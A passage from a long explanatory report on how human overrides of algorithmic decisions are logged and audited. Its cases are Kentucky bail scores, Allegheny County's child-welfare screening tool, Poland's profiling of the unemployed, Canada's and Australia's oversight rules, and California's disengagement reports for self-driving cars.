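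Kentucky judges had to explain only their departures, which may have added to the effect. Any organisation that asks staff for a reason only when they disagree with the system makes it slightly easier and safer for them to agree. Also asking for reasons in a random share of agreements would remove some of the pressure to agree.

### The same score and a different decision

In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that Black defendants gained less from Kentucky's recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, even though everyone with the same score received the same recommendation. This was mainly because judges who served areas with more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendation. The abstract and introduction of the 2025 version leave this result out.

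Stevenson concluded that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for regional trends. The two findings can be reconciled. If judges in the whiter parts of the state follow a lenient recommendation more often, white defendants benefit more statewide, even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Adjusting for region removes that difference. The adjustment helps test whether individual judges discriminate, but it leaves out the disadvantage to Black defendants who would have been released without paying bail if police had arrested them in a different county.

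US bank examiners compare overrides between groups in a similar way, and they can order a lender to explain its decisions. The Intercept reported that Kentucky's judges faced no oversight or penalty for ignoring the scores. The pattern therefore emerged only because academics looked for it.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Comparing groups can reveal unequal treatment, but judging whether the overrides were wise requires data on outcomes, which doesn't exist for many overrides. When a judge jails someone, no one can observe whether that person would have missed a court date or committed a crime in the city if released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem because the decision determines whose outcome becomes known. Lenders likewise can't observe whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid.

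Court records alone can't show how well a judge chose which defendants to jail against a score's recommendation, because no one observes what those defendants would have done if released. Suppose a score recommends release for 100 defendants, and a judge jails 20 of them anyway. Of the 80 she releases, 8 (10%) miss court or face a new arrest. If 10 of the 20 she jailed would have done the same, she chose much better than chance, but if only 2 would have, she did no better than picking 20 defendants at random.

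Assuming the best and the worst about the people in jail doesn't help much in comparing judges with an algorithm. When *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) did this with data from a large mid-Atlantic city, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumption.

### How the rota solves part of the problem

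Angelova and her colleagues used a better method, based on how the city assigns cases. Its bail court runs day and night, and about 60 judges staff it in rotation. A defendant's judge depends on the time of the arrest, so assignment is close to random among people arrested around the same time. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants, and researchers can use a lenient judge's results to learn something about the people a strict judge jailed.

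In the example, suppose that other judges see similar groups of 100 defendants. One releases 70, and 9% of them miss court or are arrested again. Another releases 90, and the figure is 11%. The first judge released 80, and her figure was 10%. These three points lie on a straight line that reaches 12% at 100 releases, so about 12 of the 100 defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if everyone had been released. Since 8 of them were among the people the first judge released, about 4 must have been among the 20 she jailed.

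The researchers then ask how the algorithm would have done if it had jailed the same number of people, choosing the 20 with the highest scores. They draw the same kind of line for only the other 80 defendants to estimate how many of them would have got into trouble. Suppose the estimate is 6.

| Who chooses the 20 to jail | Trouble among the 80 released | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | 9.6 | 12% |
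| The judge | 8 | 10% |
| The algorithm | 6 | 7.5% |

This judge does better than chance, but she would do even better by following the scores. The comparison holds the number of releases constant so that a judge who prefers to jail more people doesn't look unskilled for that reason alone.

The method depends on extending the line accurately to a release rate of 100%. In this city the line usually doesn't have to extend far, because many judges already release nearly everyone with a low score. The main result changed very little when the researchers tried a more cautious version that stops at the most lenient judge and assumes the best or the worst about everyone beyond that point.

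### Most judges do worse than the score

The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. Angelova and her colleagues estimate that for 90% of the judges, following the algorithm at the same release rate would have led to less misconduct among the people released. The average difference was 2.4 percentage points, or roughly 300 offences a year across the city.

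They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than random selection. That figure has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be less than half or nearly all. The comparison with the algorithm is more precise, with a standard error of 6 points. The researchers found a similar share when they counted only violent offences, or weighted each offence by its cost to society. A more sophisticated algorithm would have beaten more of the judges, about 95%. Economists have found something similar among managers who make exceptions to hiring tests.

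One estimate suggests, surprisingly, that the defendants the judges detained were less risky than those they released. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released missed court or were arrested again. The researchers estimate that if the judges had released everyone, the rate would have been 14.7%. Incidents would have risen from about 13.2 to 14.7 per 100 defendants, but the extra 1.5 would have come from 17 additional people, a rate of only about 9%. This calculation is sensitive to small errors in the 14.7% estimate, so I would not base detention policy on it, but it is hard to reconcile with the judges being good at identifying dangerous defendants.

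The setting was also unfavourable to the judges. They generally decided before the hearing, from a written report. Hearings lasted less than five minutes, prosecutors almost never attended, and defence lawyers said little. Judges with more time and better information might do better. The outcome measure also has a weakness, because both the algorithm and the study treat a new arrest as misconduct, even though arrests depend partly on where the police patrol.

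### What the better judges do differently

About 10% of the judges beat the algorithm. A judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half fairly well (a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise), so their success wasn't just luck. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges, like the two reviewers in the first example. Experience, gender, race, political party and a law degree made no detectable difference. Only police work did, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to beat the algorithm.

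The two groups used the facts in the algorithm, such as prior arrests, in almost the same way. They differed in how they used everything else:

- The weaker judges were harsher on defendants who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted much. They were more lenient than the better judges when the report noted an aggravating factor, which did predict trouble.
- The weaker judges set money bail more often. The better ones more often ordered supervision, or conditions dealing with drugs and alcohol.
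- After a case in which a different defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points for several shifts. The better judges' rate barely moved.
- In a survey that 28 judges answered, the better ones gave less weight to race and more to mental health, addiction and financial resources.

These comparisons are suggestive and the survey is small, but they point to a practical use of override records. A court could tell its judges that a missing phone number is a poor reason to jail someone, and send them regular feedback on what happened to the people they released. It could also add the useful facts to the algorithm, as Angelova and her colleagues suggest.

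Using the results to discipline individual judges would be much harder. The average judge in the study had about 610 cases and released about 500 people. With a misconduct rate near 16%, chance alone gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, which is more than the average gap between the judges and the algorithm. The researchers say their estimates are generally too imprecise to judge individuals reliably. To act on such figures, a professional body would need many more cases per person or would have to read the case files.

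Public pressure doesn't seem to improve overrides either. A later study, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), looked at judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and shortly afterwards they returned to normal. Misconduct hardly changed, so pressure from voters had made the judges more cautious but no more accurate.

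### Allegheny County's score for calls about children

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used an algorithm in child protection since August 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline to report a concern about a child, a screener decides whether to send an investigator ("screen in") or close the report ("screen out"). State law requires an investigation of the most serious allegations, so screeners mostly use their discretion in cases of possible neglect.

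The Allegheny Family Screening Tool searches county records on the people in the household, including earlier child-welfare reports, time in jail and use of public services. It produces a score from 1 to 20, where a higher score means a greater chance that the county will later remove the child from the home. The screener sees the score along with the caller's allegations. The highest scores trigger a "mandatory" screen-in, but a supervisor can approve an override.

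A Kentucky judge could override alone with a few words, but a screener who wants to close a high-scoring report has to persuade a second person. This extra step helps prevent mistaken overrides that could leave a child in danger. It does less to protect families from unnecessary investigations, because a screener who follows a high score needs nobody's approval.

### When the tool showed the wrong scores

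For part of the tool's early use, a technical fault caused some of its inputs to be miscalculated, and screeners saw wrong scores without knowing it. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen.

The researchers found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. Screeners who relied entirely on the displayed score would have treated a correct 19 the same as a 19 that should have been a 12. They had not simply ignored the tool, because their decisions changed after the county introduced it.

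The radiologists in the mammogram experiment did much worse than the screeners when their AI system was wrong, most likely because the screeners had other sources of information. The screeners knew what the caller had alleged and could look up much of the family's history in county records. If the score was low but the file showed a long history of serious reports, they could see that something was wrong. An employer or a bank that wants its reviewers to catch errors should therefore give them the underlying file and enough time to read it.

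The study measures whether screeners departed from wrong scores. It doesn't prove that their decisions were right for the child, because even a corrected score is only a prediction. It also provides little evidence of how well screeners would catch an error if the records they could see showed no sign of it.

Agencies should never deliberately show screeners false scores for real children, but they could test screeners with altered scores on old, closed reports, much as airports test X-ray screeners with fictional weapons.

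### Racial disparity in Allegheny County

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues analysed four years of the county's decisions. If the algorithm alone had decided, the screen-in rate for Black children would have been 20 percentage points higher than for white children. With the screeners' decisions, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, the screeners said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. The accuracy results were more mixed.

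The 20-point figure is hypothetical, because the county never let the algorithm decide alone. The comparison also doesn't show whether the tool increased or reduced disparities from their pre-2016 levels. Katherine Rittenhouse and two of the tool's designers studied that question and found that racial gaps narrowed after its introduction. The designers have an interest in the answer. Still, both findings could be true, because a tool can make screeners more consistent even if following it blindly would be worse.

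Overrides reduced the racial gap in Pittsburgh and apparently widened it in Kentucky, so an agency has to check its own records to learn whether human discretion protects or harms minorities.

Critics also object to what goes into the score. In *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), Marissa Gerchick and colleagues, several of them at the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that the designers' choices build in values that are open to dispute. For example, the score uses records of public services, which cover poor families far more fully than families who pay for private therapy. Screeners can correct for this in individual cases, but they can't add the missing records of richer families.

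Oregon stopped using a similar tool in 2022. Allegheny County, which had already revised its own, was still using it in January 2023. That month the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the county's tool discriminated against people with disabilities.

### The data and access that these studies needed

None of this research would have been possible with a simple count of overrides. The researchers needed:

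- The exact output and its inputs. De-Arteaga and her colleagues could find the wrong scores only because they could recalculate them. Kentucky's database stored the risk levels but not the points, so Albright had to rebuild the points from their components.
- A code for each decision-maker, and the rule that assigned the cases. Without the rota, Angelova and her colleagues could not have estimated what jailed defendants would have done.
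- Whatever else the decision-maker knew. Angelova's team collected copies of the reports that judges read. Kentucky's data don't show what judges and court employees discussed on the phone.
- Outcomes, which often belong to another agency. A child-protection office may not know that a child it screened out later arrived at a hospital with an injury.

Researchers also need permission to use the records. Kentucky's courts shared their data with Albright under an agreement, and Allegheny County gave its records to outside academics whose findings were sometimes unwelcome. Other agencies may be less willing, since an analysis like the one in the mid-Atlantic city could embarrass most of their staff. A legislature that funds a scoring tool could make research access a condition of the funding. The records could identify each judge or screener by a code instead of a name, which would be enough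 for this research and would make it harder to rank individuals using noisy estimates.

Random assignment is the easiest of these requirements to meet, but many workplaces lack it. If a bank sends its most difficult loan files to its most experienced officer, her record will look bad however good she is. The bank could keep that practice for most files and assign one in five at random. After a few years, it could fairly compare its officers as a group with the model, including by estimating how the applicants the officers refused would have repaid.

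## Override logs and accountable officials in government

Kentucky judges overrode most recommendations to release defendants without money bail. Clerks in Poland's public employment service could also override a computer's recommendation, but in early statistics they changed only about 0.58% of its results. Before a department launches an automated system, Canada now asks whether staff can override it and whether anyone will log the overrides. Australia requires each federal agency to name an official accountable for how the agency implements government policy on AI.

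### Three profiles for Poland's unemployed

From May 2014, job centres gave every registered unemployed person one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could apply for. *E-government in the welfare state* (2016), by the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon Foundation, explains that software recommended the profile using 24 pieces of information, each worth 0 to 8 points. Eight came from the person's registration, such as age and gender. A clerk supplied the other 16 in an interview, choosing each answer from a fixed list. A higher total meant the person seemed harder to employ. The software, which used simple rules and no AI, compared the total with fixed boundaries to choose which profile to recommend.

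The shares in this table come from the Berlin research institute HIIG, which reported them in January 2018.

| Profile | Typical person | Help available | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Qualified, active and likely to find work soon | Job placement, sometimes training vouchers or money to start a business | 2% |
| II | Lacks some skills or education | The widest range, including training and subsidised jobs | 65% |
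| III | Has serious difficulties, such as a chronic illness or an addiction | Special programmes, which 38% of local offices did not offer | 33% |

The labour ministry had too little money for training and job schemes, so it designed the scoring to ration them. It never tried to estimate anyone's chances of finding work. It first aimed to put 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others, and later changed the targets to 70% and 15%. It consulted neither parliament nor the public about this change, although it estimated in its own documents that hundreds of thousands of people would move to a different profile.

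### Why clerks changed so few profiles

A clerk could accept the computer's recommended profile or choose another, but had to give a reason only for choosing another. Clerks changed 0.58% of profiles in the early period, which would mean 29 changes in an office that profiled 5,000 people. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an account of the system by a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, puts the early share at "just under 1 in 100". Later counts were higher but stayed below 4%.

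Clerks had several reasons not to change the result. The rules allowed a change only in exceptional circumstances, according to Panoptykon Foundation. AlgorithmWatch reports that most staff lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and that they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Clerks also had little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, according to the EDPS. Some of the local managers who discouraged overrides also feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

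Jobseekers could do little to press for a change. They could request a new profile only if their life situation had changed, so someone who thought the clerk had entered a wrong answer had no right to a correction. Scott, Wang and colleagues (2022) note that people could not question or appeal their profile, and that those who refused profiling lost their status as unemployed. That status came with free public health insurance, so losing it was a serious threat.

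### Whether a rate of 0.58% proves rubber-stamping

Auditors would normally compare the override rate with the system's error rate, but the Polish system had no error rate. The law required help to be appropriate to each person's needs, whereas the ministry had tuned the formula to produce planned proportions of people in each profile. A profile therefore wasn't a prediction that could turn out wrong, and nobody had collected data showing how many people needed a different one.

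The log also missed some of the clerks' resistance. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that clerks disliked the algorithm and sometimes worked around it without openly correcting it, which was easy because they entered most of the answers. Suppose a clerk believes that a man with a bad back should get training, but the software puts him in profile III. She goes back to the question about his main obstacle to finding work, which has 22 possible answers, and changes "health" to a lack of qualifications. The software now returns profile II, and when she accepts it, the log records an agreement.

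The low rate doesn't seem to have come from trust in the system either. AlgorithmWatch cites an official evaluation in which 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. It also reports that in many offices the computer's result was effectively the decision, while in others staff treated it as one part of a broader assessment.

Many Polish clerks probably did rubber-stamp the results, but the override rate can't show how many. The employment service could have found out by having a second clerk interview 200 randomly chosen people again without seeing their profiles. At a rate of 0.58%, the log would contain about one change for those 200. If the second clerk chose a different profile for 30 of them, the log was missing most of the disagreement. Two clerks will also disagree with each other, so the service would need some cases in which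 neither saw the computer's result. An easier check would be to store every edit to the answers and look for an unusual number of scores just on the favourable side of a boundary.

### How the Polish system ended

Outside institutions ended the Polish employment service's profiling system. The Panoptykon Foundation went to court to obtain the interview questions and scoring rules, and published them. The Supreme Audit Office reviewed the service and found profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to be assigned to profile III, which offered the least help.

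The Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Tribunal on a narrower point. In 2018 the tribunal ruled that parliament had to specify in a statute, rather than leave to a ministerial regulation, which personal data the tool could use. The government then decided to scrap the system by December 2019.

The ruling would have been the same if clerks had overridden half of the results. The ministry held the statistics on changes and published some of them, but nobody outside it had a duty to read them or the power to act on them. Critics could therefore use the override rate, but it didn't trigger any action by itself.

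### When Canada requires a human decision

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before a system goes into production, and to update the assessment when the system's function or scope changes. Responsibility falls on the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, a senior civil servant who can change how it works.

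The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive covers systems that either support or make a decision. A Canadian version of the Polish tool would therefore fall under it, even if a clerk made the final decision. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt unless the department changes them significantly.

In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the answers to a questionnaire produce a score. The score as a percentage of the maximum determines which of four impact levels applies, and the level determines the safeguards.

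| Level | Score | Expected impact | Who makes the final decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system may decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | The system may decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | High; difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A human |

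At Levels III and IV, either the department's head or the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must also approve the system before it can operate.

### How the override questions affect the score

The questionnaire has one set of questions about risks and another about what the department does to reduce them. Two questions in the second set cover whether staff will be able to override the system and whether the department will log overrides. Each "yes" adds points for mitigation, so a department can answer "no" to both and make up the points elsewhere. Neither question covers who will read the log or whether it will also record when staff agree with the system.

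One published assessment covers a tool that Canada's immigration department uses to sort applications for temporary visas from abroad. The tool can find that a straightforward applicant meets the eligibility rules, but an officer still checks for grounds to keep the applicant out, such as a criminal record. The tool cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. The department rated the tool Level II, so the directive does not require a human to make the final decision, but a human still makes every refusal. This arrangement protects applicants well, but it means the officers' overrides would reveal little about applications the tool approved too easily.

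Promising that humans will be able to override a system can help a department avoid the requirement that a human make the final decision. If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, some of which are for that promise, the tool reduces its risk score by 15%. For example, a benefits agency's system with a risk score of 55% would be at Level III, where a human must make the final decision. The reduction would lower the score to about 47% (55 × 0.85) and move the system to Level II, which doesn't have that requirement.

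Some reduction is reasonable, since an independent review or a good appeals process makes a system safer. But the department fills in the questionnaire itself, before launch, when it has no overrides to report. It would be better to grant the reduction after a year of operation, once the department can show how often staff overrode the system and how often those overrides were correct.

### Compliance with the Canadian directive

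There is little public evidence on how well departments comply. In a 2023 consultation, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat reported that its third review had found critical gaps and "blind spots" that limited the directive's effectiveness. But the review examined the rules and did not audit whether departments followed them.

By April 2024 the government had published fewer than 20 assessments, while a register compiled by university researchers listed about 300 federal uses of automated tools. The government launched its own register of AI systems in November 2025, with more than 400 entries. Many of these systems need no assessment, because they are older than the directive or don't affect decisions about people. But an outsider can't easily tell which are exempt and which have overdue assessments. The government could add a column to its register that links to each system's assessment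 or gives the reason there isn't one.

The Treasury Board revises the directive regularly. The third review extended it beyond public services to decisions about the government's own staff. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the results of a fourth review were due in late spring 2025. The amended directive took effect that June.

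### Australia's accountable officials

Australia's rules on AI in government followed a scandal over Robodebt, a welfare debt scheme that did not use AI. Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme compared welfare recipients' reports of their income with tax records and demanded repayment when the two seemed to conflict. It often spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while unemployed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the debts, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without a proper check, under targets that rewarded volume.

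A royal commission condemned Australia's Robodebt scheme in 2023. The following year the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. It could impose penalties such as fines and demotions only on those who still worked for the government, whereas a professional body can also penalise members who have changed employers.

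The Digital Transformation Agency, which coordinates technology across the Australian government, introduced an AI policy in September 2024 that gave agencies 90 days to designate one or more accountable officials. A second version has applied since 15 December 2025. The accountable officials put the policy into practice in their agency and report new high-risk uses of AI to the Digital Transformation Agency. Defence and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

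An accountable official's job is narrower than that of a UK senior manager. The official is responsible for carrying out the policy, but not automatically for what each system does to the public. The policy's second version partly addresses this by requiring agencies to assign an owner to each in-scope use of AI and keep an internal register of these uses, with staggered deadlines. The owner is more likely than the accountable official to know how a particular system works. However, no regulator approves either of them, and the policy has no fines of its own.

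*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious register that would tie each AI system to an identified legal person. It argues that existing technical standards can establish that an AI agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. A legal person can be a company or a government agency, so the register would show whom to sue without necessarily naming an individual.

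There is little evidence of what the accountable officials have done. Agencies have published the statements on their AI use that the policy also requires, and many identify the official by job title. There seems to be no public case of an accountable official stopping a system or being disciplined over one. A February 2025 audit found the tax office's governance of AI only partly effective, but most of the work the audit examined predated the new role. The Digital Transformation Agency could fill this gap at little cost by publishing each year how many high-risk uses the officials reported and how many of those their agencies changed or abandoned.

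### Green's case against requiring human oversight

Ben Green (2021), who studies how governments use algorithms, doubts that requiring a human to make the decision, as Canada does, protects anyone. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found two flaws in them.

First, people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Reviewers often fail to notice when an algorithm is wrong, and their own overrides can make decisions worse. The bail study in the large mid-Atlantic city, where 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, supports this claim. The child-protection screeners in Allegheny County are a partial exception, because they departed from the algorithm's scores more often when the scores were wrong.

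The second flaw follows from the first. When everyone wrongly assumes that oversight works, an agency can adopt a faulty or controversial tool that the public might otherwise have rejected. If the tool causes harm, the front-line employee who was supposed to catch the error becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame while the agency and the vendor escape it. In Poland, the ministry chose the questions, kept the scoring secret and set the proportions, but each profile was formally a clerk's decision.

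Riikka Koulu also warns that human oversight in EU policy may become "an empty procedural shell" that serves to justify automation. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, notes that a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in US government AI policy, including new state legislation.

Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before they adopt it. An agency would first have to explain why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide empirical evidence that its planned form of human oversight will work. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval.

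An employment service could gather such evidence by testing clerks on old cases with planted errors. If the clerks caught few of the errors, the service couldn't present them as a safeguard. The Polish ministry would have struggled even with the first part, because it would have needed to explain how a fixed quota for each profile matched people's needs.

The proposal's trials take time, and until they finish the agency keeps using its old, untested process, which may be worse than the tool. A full trial and a public vote would be excessive for minor tools, so a government could require evidence only for tools at Canada's Levels III and IV. The EDPS (2026) checklist similarly calls for oversight in proportion to risk. Public approval also does little to protect unpopular groups. Voters may welcome a tool meant to recover money from welfare recipients, even if it often demands money that people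 don't owe.

Approval would also have to cover later changes. The Polish ministry altered its target proportions after parliament passed the law, so a single vote in 2014 would not have covered that change.

### What people lose when the human goes

Green says that simply removing the clerk, without adopting his proposal, is not the answer to his criticism of human oversight. It would often leave the people affected worse off, because a clerk can at least listen to facts for which the software has no field. Panoptykon Foundation points out that the Polish list of reasons for unemployment included neither homelessness nor time in prison. Someone who had just left prison could still explain that to a clerk.

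Even a rate of 0.58% means 5,800 changed profiles for every million people. Clerks should have made far more changes, and some of those they made may have been for the worse, but full automation would have left those people with nobody who could correct the result. Robodebt also supports keeping people involved. Before the scheme, welfare staff investigated roughly 20,000 discrepancies a year by hand. Once the scheme removed most of that work, the agency could send about 20,000 notices a week.

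The objection is weaker when the human has no real power. A clerk whose manager forbids overrides gives a jobseeker no recourse, and her presence may persuade a court that someone considered the case. It would help more to let people contest a result before a different official, who has the authority to change it and the time to hear what the software left out. That official would have an advantage over the clerk, because the person affected would bring a specific complaint.

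An appeals office would also produce a better record than the clerks' log. If it reversed 30% of contested profiles while clerks changed fewer than 1%, the agency would have good reason to investigate how clerks check profiles, even though people mostly contest the results that are most likely to be wrong. An agency that wants to remove the human from the first decision should have to show that people can appeal and that they do. Poland would first have had to give jobseekers a right to appeal.

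## Disengagement reports for self-driving cars in California

Poland's labour ministry counted how often clerks overrode its software, but nobody outside the ministry had a duty to read the figures. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published a similar annual count of disengagements for each self-driving car company, and journalists used it to rank the companies. Companies could improve their rank without making their cars safer, and in April 2026 the DMV dropped the reporting requirement.

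### What counted as a disengagement

Companies that test self-driving cars on California's roads usually start with an employee, the test driver, behind the wheel. A disengagement occurs when automated driving ends because the system hands control back or the driver takes it. The California Code of Regulations, in *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, limited the term to cases where the technology had failed or safety required the driver to take over immediately, which excluded routine cases such as switching the system off to park.

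A disengagement is an override, in the sense used for loan officers and judges, only when the driver chooses to take over. When the system detects a fault and hands back control, the driver isn't disagreeing with it. The annual totals combined both kinds of disengagement.

From 2014, companies with testing permits had to report the date and location of each disengagement, with a plain-language description of its cause. They also had to report how many miles each car had driven in automated mode, so anyone could calculate a disengagement rate. But the requirement had large gaps. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) lists the exemptions, which include testing on private roads, in other states and in simulation, as well as simpler driver-assistance systems. Companies also didn't have to report disengagements for cars operating under a deployment permit, which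 a company needs before it can charge passengers.

The exemption for deployed cars mattered more as the industry grew. Companies drove about 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025. By then, Waymo, Google's sister company, had driven 32.3 million miles with passengers in the state since 2023, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A 2024 bill, the California Legislature's *CA AB3061*, would have extended the reporting requirement to deployed cars, but it did not become law.

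### How the ranking misled

Journalists compared companies by dividing each one's test miles by its disengagements. In the reports for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu came first with 18,050 miles per disengagement, up from 206 the year before. Waymo had about 13,200 and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise had about 12,200. The DMV warned that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies, but the calculation was easy and there was little other data to use.

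Baidu's score came from six disengagements in 108,300 miles. With so few, the true average could plausibly have been anywhere from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles per disengagement, so the reports could not show whether Baidu's cars were better or worse than Waymo's. More test miles would have solved this problem, but not the three described next.

The first is the choice of roads. Suppose two companies test identical cars, which need a takeover once every 20,000 miles on freeways and once every 2,000 miles in the city:

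| | Freeway miles | City miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company A | 80,000 | 20,000 | 4 + 10 = 14 | 7,143 |
| Company B | 20,000 | 80,000 | 1 + 40 = 41 | 2,439 |

Company A can look almost three times as good as another company with the same car if it drives a smaller share of its miles on local streets. Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, an analysis of early reports, found that 112 of Waymo's 124 disengagements happened on local streets. Readers could not properly correct for road type because the reports did not break down each car's monthly mileage by type of road.

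Companies also decided for themselves whether safety had required a takeover. Google's early reports described replaying takeovers in a simulator to see what the car would have done. Suppose two companies each record 500 takeovers in 100,000 miles of testing. One that reports every takeover its drivers thought necessary might count 50, while one that reports only those where the simulated car hits something might count 5. The first would report 2,000 miles per disengagement and the second 20,000, and both can argue that they followed the rule.

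Finally, a company could improve its score by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over. Suppose drivers take over 50 times in 100,000 miles, and two of those takeovers prevent a crash. If they wait longer and take over only 25 times in the same distance, the score doubles from 2,000 to 4,000 miles per takeover, even if a driver reacts too late to prevent one of the two crashes.

Disengagement rates can fall without anyone telling drivers to intervene less. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that this may happen as drivers come to trust a car, even if the system hasn't changed. A bank that published each loan officer's override rate would have the same problem, because officers can lower the rate just by agreeing with the system more often.

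The companies disliked the reports too. FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020) summarises their complaint that disengagements were not a relevant or accurate measure of technical progress. They stood to benefit from disclosing less, but the critics included Waymo and Cruise, which were near the top of the ranking.

### What researchers could still learn

Individual entries were more useful than the totals. In *California's self-driving car reports are imperfect, but they're better than nothing*, the journalist Hawkins considered them the public's best view of how testing was going. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) used language-processing software to extract causes and effects from the descriptions that companies filed between 2014 and 2020.

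Researchers needed such methods partly because the DMV had not set categories for causes. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) notes that different studies sorted the causes differently, so their results are hard to compare. Some descriptions were also too vague to sort. Eight companies, including Waymo and Cruise, had to clarify their 2017 reports at the DMV's request, according to Consumer Watchdog.

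From 2015 to 2017 only, the reports included how long test drivers took to take control after the car alerted them. Vinayak Dixit and colleagues calculated in 2016 that drivers took 0.83 seconds on average, and that they reacted more slowly as the cars accumulated miles. The researchers interpreted this as growing trust. Slower reactions are also a warning sign, because they leave a safety driver less time to prevent a crash.

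A survey discussed in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found that automatic disengagements fell as companies gained experience, while the rate of takeovers by drivers stayed high. The survey's explanation is that people still didn't trust the technology. But drivers may also have been catching mistakes that the system couldn't detect, in which case their distrust was justified. Distinguishing the two would require replaying each takeover to see what would have happened without it, using data that the companies had but the public did not.

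The reports were probably most informative about a single company over time. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) used them to model how often individual cars disengaged over two years, and found a rate of about 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles for both Waymo and Cruise. If a company keeps driving on the same roads and giving its drivers the same instructions, a rise in its rate after a software update is worth investigating. An outsider would need to know that those conditions had stayed the same, and the DMV could have required companies to report any change.

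### What companies report now

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Companies no longer file disengagement reports, and instead report several narrower events, along with crashes and miles driven:

| Event | What counts | Where it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System failure | A driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Cars with a driver, in testing and deployment |
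| Immobilisation | A car stops in an active traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on site or remotely | Driverless cars, in testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Testing only |
| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer alleges that the car broke a traffic law | Testing and deployment |

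Companies report monthly during testing and quarterly after deployment. The DMV gave them 120 days to prepare for the new testing reports.

The new rules fix two of the old weaknesses by covering cars that carry paying passengers and giving companies a standard list of causes for system failures, such as software, weather or construction. They also address prolonged stops, which disengagement reports mostly missed. During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. Until the new rules, the DMV learned of such stops only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly.

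California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains the change largely by agreeing with companies' argument that disengagements are often routine and are less connected with safety than any other available measure. The old regulation defined disengagements as only failures and takeovers that safety required, but the DMV describes it as requiring reports of any deactivation, including routine ones. If companies were reporting routine takeovers anyway, the DMV could have clarified and enforced the definition.

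### Objections to the new reports

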